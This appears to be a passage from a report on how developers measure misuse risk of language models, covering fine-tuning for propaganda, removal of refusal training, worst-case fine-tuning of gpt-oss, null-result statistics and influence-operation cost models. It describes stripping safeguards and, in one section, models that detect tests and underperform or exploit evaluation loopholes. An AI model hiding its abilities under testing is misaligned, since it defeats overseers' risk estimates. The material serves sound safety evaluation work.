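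| Decoding settings | How randomly the program picks tokens | Settings tried, outputs per setting |
| Version without refusal training | Whether the model complies | Computation and data needed to make it |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Words of training text, passes through it, computing cost |
| Tools | What the model can look up or run | Tools provided, calls allowed, engineering hours |
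| Human selection and editing | The finished text | Outputs read per output kept, minutes of editing |

Testers who try several wordings can overestimate the success rate if they choose the best wording and report its rate from the same outputs. Suppose they try 20 wordings, each with a true success rate of 10%, and draw 20 outputs from each. The best-scoring wording will appear to succeed about 24% of the time. To avoid this, they can choose the wording using one set of outputs and measure its success rate on another.

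The best decoding setting depends on the success criterion, such as whether the text must fool readers or get past a filter. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which people found GPT-2's text harder to recognize as machine-written when it was generated with top-k truncation. But truncation made the text easier for OpenAI's simple detector to identify. The detector was right 74% of the time about the largest GPT-2 model's unrestricted output, and 93% of the time when top-k was 40.

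Testers can use a version without refusal training to distinguish what a model is able to write from what it refuses to write. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, even though the models had safeguards. That share is probably an underestimate for models with public weights, since users can remove the safeguards. A developer usually has a version from before refusal training, so it can run this test more easily than an outsider could.

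The order of the table also depends on how many texts the user wants. Fine-tuning takes time mostly once, while selection and editing take time for every text. If fine-tuning takes 40 hours and saves ten minutes of editing per article, the user recovers those hours after 240 articles. A spammer might therefore fine-tune, while a forger who needs one article would probably edit it by hand.

### The Middlebury study of GPT-2

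In 2019, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, an OpenAI research partner, studied whether extremists could turn GPT-2 into a flexible generator of propaganda by fine-tuning it on manifesto-length texts. They report the work in an appendix to the paper by Solaiman and colleagues.

The researchers assembled four datasets. The white supremacist set contained manifestos by people who had committed or attempted mass shootings, and the Islamist set contained English translations of several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set contained a book and 22 issues of a magazine. The Marxist-Leninist set contained mostly older works, including Mao's Little Red Book, because recent texts by extremists outside government were rare.

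The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each dataset for 500 epochs, where an epoch is normally one full pass through the training text. They said they chose 500 to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it does badly on anything new. This is surprising because more passes usually make overfitting worse. A model trained on the same speeches hundreds of times may just reproduce them, and the researchers reported no search for copied passages.

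They then generated about 50 outputs from each model, all starting from the same unfinished sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. For each output, they had the model continue the opening phrase, used the last sentence of its continuation as the next prompt, repeated this three times, and joined the four pieces. They also drew several dozen samples from each model without a prompt.

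Chaining is a harder test than drawing one short text, because every piece has to be coherent. If each piece were coherent 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of the chains would be coherent throughout. In practice, an incoherent piece would tend to make the next one incoherent too, since its last sentence becomes the prompt.

To measure whether the outputs kept to their ideology, the researchers used word statistics. The main one, tf-idf, gives a high score to words that are common in one text but rare in the others:

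tf-idf = frequency of the word in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

The top ten words for each fine-tuned model matched its ideology, while those for the original GPT-2 covered various subjects. A clustering program sorted the outputs into four topics by vocabulary, and the ideologies separated clearly. A second program separated three themes, but right-wing extremism did not stand out as a topic.

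These results show that the models learned the vocabulary, but they don't show that the texts would convince anyone, because neither the word scores nor the clusters depend on word order. Shuffling every word in an output would make it unreadable without changing its scores. One white supremacist output contained several lines arguing against Christianity before returning to its usual position. The researchers traced this to a manifesto that set out opposing arguments to rebut them.

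They planned a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the outputs from real extremist texts. CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a later British study, noted that no one had yet evaluated whether fine-tuning could produce truly credible extremist content.

In a small sample from the study, a detector called Grover recognized far fewer of the fine-tuned outputs than of ordinary GPT-2 text. It still labeled human writing correctly nearly every time, so even a few texts from one account flagged as machine-written would be grounds for suspicion.

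*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 took hours without state-of-the-art computing equipment, and that a model tuned on white supremacist text could not easily be changed to write Islamist text. Someone who wanted propaganda for several ideologies would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each one.

### Persuasion at each level of human effort

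An experiment on propaganda comes closer to measuring what elicitation adds, because readers were the judges. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) started with six articles from covert campaigns that were probably aligned with Iran or Russia. Each made a claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall.

For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article and three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of style. They kept three outputs per topic, discarding only those that were too short or too long. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated their agreement with the six claims. Each person read articles on only two of the topics, and the other four served as the control.

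The researchers then edited the prompt by hand, replacing the excerpt with a plain statement of the claim and correcting the English in the examples. They also selected among the outputs by hand.

| What people read | Work done by people | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No article | None | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all outputs | Supply an excerpt and three examples | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, outputs that made the claim | Also read 18 articles and discard two | 45.6% |
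| GPT-3, edited prompt | Write out the claim and correct the examples | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | Write the article | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best of three | Edit the prompt and find the most persuasive output | 52.7% |

Most of the effect required little work. The unselected articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, and all further effort added 9.2. Discarding two articles was enough to make the difference from the original propaganda statistically insignificant.

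The last figure is probably a little too high. Goldstein and colleagues used the same survey responses to pick the best of the three outputs and to measure its effect, so some outputs ranked first partly by chance. If readers were spread evenly over the articles, each article had about 390, and chance alone could raise the figure for the best of three by as much as about two points. A propagandist would also need a survey, or good judgment, to pick the same output.

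Editing the prompts made the claim clearer and the examples better at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Editing may also have given GPT-3 an advantage, because readers later rated the same statement that appeared in the edited prompt. To check their measure of persuasion, Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-3's articles with the originals on trustworthiness and writing quality, and GPT-3's articles did at least as well.

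The benefit of selection varied by topic. Most outputs were about as persuasive as the original article, but two of the three on the border wall and one of the three on Syrian oil did significantly worse.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI went much further in 2025, while deciding whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

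The testers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet some goal. They rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser.

The biology results improved a great deal. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the experts' roughly 20%, but it remained below experts at debugging laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browser, which took less effort than the rest of the work.

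Elicitation did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. The model had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals could not help. It seldom found anything useful with the browser. Training on 264 hacking exercises raised its score on harder ones by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, including choosing the best of several possible actions at each step, added no more than four percentage points.

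More tries would help, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but an attacker on a live system would find it hard to stay hidden after so many failures.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

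Even this was not an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also did not fine-tune the competing open models, which may make gpt-oss look more capable by comparison than it is.

OpenAI's method is a useful template for misuse trials, but we can't apply its scores to false news articles because no one measured whether readers found the model's texts convincing. The propaganda experiment measured persuasion, but it used only prompts and selection. We therefore don't know how much more persuasive a million dollars of fine-tuning would make a false article.

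By 2026, proposed safety standards had begun to include worst-case fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it a necessary step before a developer releases the weights of a frontier model. The framework comes from two Chinese organizations, Concordia AI and Z.AI, and Z.AI develops such models. It recommends testing a model against existing alternatives, and testing it again after any material change to its training, tools or form of release.

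### Why elicitation can reorder the topics

Elicitation improves a model's output on some topics much more than on others, so a ranking of topics based on plain requests may change with elicitation. Giving the model a page of facts could greatly improve a false report about a small-town bank but would add little to one about a famous singer.

Refusals complicate this further. In an invented example of per-try success rates for three topics, the model always complies on the singer and the bank. On a notorious vaccine hoax, it complies only 10% of the time, but 70% of the articles it does write are convincing.

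| Topic | Plain request | Background documents | No refusal training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous singer | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Small-town bank | 2% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| Vaccine hoax | 7% | 7% | 70% | 70% |

With plain requests, the singer is the easiest topic and the bank is the hardest. Background documents make the bank easier than the hoax, and removing refusal training makes the hoax the easiest. The effect is even larger for users who retry. Their chance of getting at least one convincing article about the bank in ten tries is 18% with plain requests and over 99% with documents.

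There is some evidence that users can supply information a model lacks. In Vykopal and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph of background was enough to fix the implausible war articles, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions from a passage in the prompt. For this reason, Tse and colleagues advise developers not to rely on filtering alone.

The evidence for fine-tuning is more mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well. They suggest that training it on more biology text might therefore help attackers little in the short term. But OpenAI only halved the data, whereas a local bank manager may appear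 in thousands of times fewer documents than a celebrity.

Background documents and fine-tuning also require someone to have the facts. A resident could describe the bank from memory in five minutes, while a foreign propagandist might search for hours and find nothing. Documents therefore help most where the training data are thin but the information is easy to get elsewhere. Testers will also probably write better prompts on subjects they know. Giving each topic the same number of hours only partly solves this problem, but it keeps testers from spending most of their effort on their favorite topics.

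### The strongest attacker or the likely one

Researchers disagree about how much effort testers should put into elicitation. Some think developers should use the strongest elicitation they can, at least before releasing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that open weights have "no undo button". A new fine-tuning method could make a model much more dangerous a year after its release. Testing only the methods people use now would miss this risk, and even the strongest methods available may miss some of it.

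The other view is that testers should try as hard as realistic misusers would. Solaiman and colleagues divided misusers into people with little skill, people who can program moderately well, and highly skilled groups such as those backed by governments. In 2019 OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. A success rate measured after a million dollars of fine-tuning would greatly overstate the risk from these people. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe the most skilled groups nearly as well.

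A well-funded attacker may also have alternatives to AI. A government that can afford to fine-tune a large model can hire writers, and in an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, articles from real campaigns persuaded about as many people as GPT-3's did. The benefit of AI to such a group may be volume. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a real state-backed campaign, found evidence that AI tools increased the number of articles and the range of their subjects. For ordinary propaganda, the cost per article may therefore be more informative than the highest success rate. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where expertise is scarce and harder to hire.

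Much of the dispute depends on whether skilled attackers share their work. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time as released and 70% of the time after expert fine-tuning. If one misuser in a hundred does the fine-tuning and keeps the result private, the average success rate is 5.65%. If that person publishes the modified model and half of the misusers download it, the average rises to 37.5%. Tse and colleagues warn of this, because unskilled users can run a modified model they could not have made themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions, so this is a realistic possibility.

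A realistic test of an open model should therefore include at least the removal of refusals, which is cheap to do and easy to share. Expensive fine-tuning is easier to justify when the harm is severe and few people have the skill to cause it than when many people can already cause it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers describe the likely attackers before releasing a model. Testers could use such a profile to choose which methods to include, provided they update it as the methods become cheaper.

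Developers can test a model both with plain requests and after the strongest fine-tuning. If it succeeds 5% of the time with plain requests and 8% after fine-tuning, it hardly matters which result the risk estimate uses. If it succeeds 70% of the time after fine-tuning, the developer needs to know how likely it is that someone will do that fine-tuning and share the result.

### Models that underperform in tests

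All of these methods can fail to bring out an ability a model has. This is called under-elicitation, and it usually has an ordinary cause, such as a poor prompt or a faulty tool. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might have fixed some of these problems, so its low scores may partly reflect the test setup.

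A more troubling possibility is that the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting loopholes could make a score too high. If the model refuses more often or writes worse text when it detects a test, the measured risk could be too low.

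Drawing more outputs does not make up for weak elicitation. Suppose a model writes a convincing false article in 3% of tests but 30% of the time in ordinary use. With 10,000 test outputs, the 95% confidence interval would be narrow, from 2.7% to 3.3%, but the rate in ordinary use would still be ten times the estimate.

Testers can make their requests look more like ordinary ones, for example by removing standard test wording. They can also fine-tune the model on a few successful articles about unrelated subjects. A few examples can't teach it much about a new subject, so a large jump in the success rate would suggest that it could already write such articles. Testers should do this with a version that has no refusal training, because otherwise the jump might only mean that the model had stopped refusing. If the rate doesn't change, the model may lack the ability, or the examples may not have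 been enough to bring it out.

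## What a result with few or no successes shows

Suppose a developer asks a model 300 times for a false report about a small-town bank, and the judge rejects every output. This is a null result. The model may be unable to write a convincing report, or its per-try success rate, p, may be low enough that all 300 tries failed.

### The rule of three

If the trials are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a null result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

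p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 trials, the upper bound is 1%. If p were exactly 1%, a tester would see 300 failures in a row 5% of the time. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, near 3.7/n.)

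At a success rate of 1% per try, a user who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 300 has a 95% chance. To bring the upper bound on the chance of at least one success down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 trials with no successes for every try the user can make, or roughly 5,800 for a user with 100 tries. If the weights are public, the user's tries have no fixed limit, so no number of trials is enough to establish that bound.

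A few successes raise the bound only moderately. It is about 4.7/n after one success and 6.3/n after two, so one success in 300 trials raises it from 1.0% to 1.6%. But if the judge was right, even one success shows that the model can write the text, while a null result doesn't show whether it can.

Testers have to count successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses.

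The rule of three also assumes independence. Testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a template that fails once will probably fail again. Suppose the 300 trials come from 12 templates with 25 prompts each, and the correlation within a template is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, which gives an effective sample size of 88 and an upper bound of 3.3%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is rough and prefers to model the spread between templates directly. With a Beta distribution for that spread, the bound is 2.0%, twice the 1% from the rule of three.

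If the 300 trials instead cover 300 topics with one try each, the 1% applies only to the average success rate across topics. A model that always succeeds on one topic in a hundred would still produce no successes in 5% of such tests.

### How much a null result should change a risk estimate

A developer may also want to know how strongly a null result favors one harm rate over another. Kaur's article, a single-author preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, answers this with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the rate is either p₁, which would be unacceptable, or a lower, acceptable rate p₀. The ratio is the probability of a null result at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one:

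likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies the earlier odds of the unacceptable rate by this number. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If all 520 are clean, the ratio for rates of 0.1% and 0.05% is 0.77. A developer who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts lower the ratio to 0.1, and the same developer would go from 50% to 9%.

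The number of clean prompts needed is roughly −ln(target ratio) / (p₁ − p₀), so it grows tenfold when both rates fall tenfold. Kaur compares each rate with half that rate, and the figures follow from the exact formula.

| Unacceptable rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
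| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

These numbers depend heavily on the acceptable rate. If that rate is close to zero instead of 0.5%, the same 458 clean prompts lower the odds of the 1% rate about a hundredfold.

Kaur's algebra is sound, but one conclusion needs qualifying. Kaur writes that a clean result outweighs a single failure when harm is common enough, and that with 520 prompts and a 1% rate the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. At that rate, however, a single failure also favors the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

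### The positive control

A null result is worth something only if the procedure would have succeeded on a capable model. If the prompts are poor or the judge is too strict, even a model that could write the report about the bank will produce no successes. Kaur therefore rewrites the likelihood ratio with two probabilities that describe the procedure as well as the model. One, q₁, is the chance that the procedure gets a harmful output from a model with elevated risk. The other, q₀, is the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. After n independent null results,

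likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single null result divides the odds by nine. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, it cuts them by only a third, because the procedure succeeds almost as often on acceptable models. If the two are equal, as when a procedure never works on any model, a null result leaves the odds unchanged.

To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a reference model they know can produce the harmful text. They run the same procedure on it and count how often they succeed. For the bank report, the reference could be a version of the model without refusal training that has already written convincing reports from background documents. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting success rate.

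The control needs enough runs to estimate q₁ precisely. If the procedure succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the estimate of q₁ is 90%, but its 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. With q₀ at 10%, a null result cuts the odds ninefold if q₁ is 90%, but less than threefold if q₁ is 68%. Measuring q₀ is harder, since testers would need a model they already know is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for q₀, which makes the null result look weaker than it is.

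The reference also has to behave like the model under test. If only the tested model underperforms when it detects a test, the control will make the null result look too reassuring.

When testers adapt their prompts as they go, n is the number of campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. The 200 attempts that an automated attacker made on each scenario in the Beam tests would also count as one trial per scenario. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

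### What one try per request misses

Many safety tests try each of several hundred requests only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this can miss. They sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, first taking one output per request and then 10,000.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one try | With 10,000 tries |
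|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes the sampling setting as well as the number of tries. The single output was generated by always choosing the most probable token, while the 10,000 were sampled at a temperature of 1. An automated judge also scored every output, and some of the increase could come from failures it scored as successes, since more tries give it more chances to make that mistake.

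Since 10,000 outputs per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful output by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful text, that text counts as a thousandth of a success. The average over all outputs, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's success rate. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, but it requires access to the weights.

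Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated success rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rewording. So even thousands of tries without a success on one wording may be weak evidence of how often another wording of the same request would succeed.

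### Forecasting from a small sample

Users will collectively try far more wordings than testers can. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the results from the near misses in a small test. Feng and colleagues' SABER extends the number of tries on the same requests, whereas this method extends the number of different queries. It has four steps:

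1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the harmful behavior. This is p for a single prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
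4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives a score of −(ln n + b) / a, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose the tenth-highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is −2.0, the highest is −1.5, and the line runs through both. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.5 to the score.

| Number of queries | Score of the top query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
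| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. They chose it partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

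They forecast three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, or the success rate of the best prompt.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one harmful output if users send each of the n queries once.

Aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low. If 100,000 queries each have only a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

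For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a model generate 100,000 queries on each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training. They report that 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the worst-query tests, which started from as few as 100 queries, the share was 72%.

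The average error in the worst-query tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Jones and colleagues compared the method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The log-normal fit had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

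In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence containing dangerous information. Calculating this takes little compute, but it leaves out responses that give the same information in other words. It would be nearly useless for false news articles, since a convincing article can be written in countless ways.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to a misuse trial, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a keyword, though a keyword doesn't show that the instructions would work. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the test set contained no query with an elicitation probability above 50% but the larger set did, the method correctly predicted that the larger set would contain one 75% of the time.

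The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Neither assumption is safe when someone is determined to misuse the model. All the models date from 2024. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day.

### Later tests and a developer's forecasts

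Both Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) point out that better estimates for individual queries could replace the single-sentence proxy. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests in the larger group probably had near-duplicates in the smaller one.

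In a harder test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the Gumbel method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it covered only eight times as many prompts as the test.

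Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain why the method overestimated risk in one study and underestimated it in the other. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high. The forecast will be too low if the true scores rise faster than the line, or if the test misses a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. For example, if one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in actual use will include about 100. A forecast from 1,000 plain requests for false reports about the bank could also be too low, because if none of them supplies local documents, the top ten scores may carry no information about requests that do.

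They propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. Small changes to one model cut the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a different way of forecasting. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model in place of the old one and measures how often the new model misbehaves. This estimates rates directly, without the Gumbel method, and OpenAI checked the results after release. In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests before release provide little evidence of how often a behavior will occur in use.

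The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, they registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behavior. Across all the versions, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of around ten. Much of the error came from imperfect simulation, such as web searches that returned different results. Less of it came from changes in what users asked.

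The method can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for those. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a day of a billion messages. Requests for false reports about one small-town bank are probably far rarer in ordinary traffic, so a replay of past conversations might not include any.

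## From success rates to a release decision

Suppose a developer finds that a model writes a convincing false article in half of its attempts. To estimate release risk, the developer also has to estimate what people would do with the articles and what they could do without the model's help.

| Step from success rate to harm | What sampled trials contribute |
|---|---|
| Who would try | Nothing |
| How often they would try | Nothing directly, though low costs may attract more people |
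| Which topics they would choose | The success rate on each topic, but not how popular it is with misusers |
| What a usable text costs them | The number of tries per success |
| How far the text spreads | Nothing |
| What it changes | Something, if the judges are readers and the testers measure their beliefs |
| What they could do without the model | Something, if testers run the same trials on older models and human writers |

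A high success rate adds little harm if another step limits the operation. Suppose an operation publishes 100 false articles a month, each reaches 2,000 people, and 1% of them change their minds, for a total of 2,000 changed minds. If the operation could have published 60 such articles without the model, the model accounts for 800 of the changed minds. A new model that succeeds twice as often would save the operators time, but if their outlets take only 100 articles a month, the total stays at 2,000.

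### The labor cost of a usable text

Trials take the most labor of the seven steps. Suppose checking an output takes one minute and writing the text by hand takes thirty. If the per-try success rate is p, an operator must check 1/p outputs on average to find a usable text, which takes 1/p minutes. The model saves labor only if p is above 1/30, or about 3.3%.

| Per-try success rate | Minutes per usable text | Minutes saved |
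|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −20 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 2 | 28 |
| 100% | 1 | 29 |

Doubling p from 5% to 10% saves this operator ten minutes per text, while doubling it from 50% to 100% saves only one. The break-even point also depends on how carefully the operator has to check. If verifying names and dates takes ten minutes instead of one, the model saves labor only when it succeeds more than a third of the time.

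The time needed to get a usable article varies by topic, and a pooled success rate hides the variation. At the rates used earlier, a usable article takes two minutes for the famous singer (50%) and 50 minutes for the small-town bank (2%), an average of 26 minutes. Calculating from the pooled rate of 26% would give less than four minutes. An operator who wanted the bank story would do better to write it by hand or spend some time finding background documents for the model.

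An unattended bulk operation publishes everything, so raising p from 50% to 95% would cut its bad posts from 5,000 in 10,000 to 500. A small operator who discards the failures would save less than a minute per text from the same improvement.

### A cost model for influence operations

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, applied this reasoning to short social media posts. A worker who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L per post. If reviewing a model's output is α times as fast as writing a post, and generating the output costs c, the model is cheaper when

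(w / (αL) + c) / p < w / L

Solving for p gives a break-even rate of

p = 1/α + cL/w

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and speeds of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports, almost all about Russian operations. The range for α, 2 to 10, came from studies of programmers who used AI assistants. Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, the average break-even rate was 25%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. That average is much higher than 3.3% mainly because Musser assumed reviewing is at most ten times as fast as writing, not thirty.

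If 75% of outputs were usable, the model would save an operator about $3 million over 10 million posts, or roughly two thirds of the cost of writing them. The 95% interval for the saving is $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Musser also estimated how much a provider could deter operators by monitoring its service, assuming each detection would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the operator's only alternative was to write by hand, the provider would need to detect about 4% of outputs to remove the incentive to use the model. If the operator could switch to a model with public weights that was usable 70% of the time, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the 10 million posts.

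Cheaper generation lowers the break-even rate only a little, because most of the cost is the reviewer's time. Musser allowed for generation costs of up to 2.4 cents per post. If generation were free and the other ranges stayed the same, the average break-even rate would fall from about 25% to 20%.

Better models have probably made the break-even threshold less informative. In the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 16 of GPT-3's 18 articles made the intended claim. By that lenient standard, a model from 2020 was already far above break-even. Further gains in reliability save less money as long as someone reads every post. On Musser's assumptions, raising the share of usable posts from 75% to 100% would cut the cost from about 33% to 25% of the cost of writing them by hand.

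The operator saves more by no longer reading the generated posts. Musser put the average cost of a handwritten post at 44 cents and that of generating one at about a cent. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% might therefore matter more than raising it from 50% to 95%, if it convinces the operator that nobody needs to check the posts.

### OpenAI's decision of November 2019

OpenAI used marginal reasoning when it decided to release the full GPT-2 model, which means judging how much a release would add to what people can already do. When it released the 774-million-parameter version in August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. It wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

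In November, OpenAI wrote that it was "more inclined to release" the full GPT-2 model because the model's mean credibility score was only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version's, by 0.19 points in the Cornell follow-up. This result compared the full model with the next smaller size, whereas the August result concerned how convincing GPT-2 was at all.

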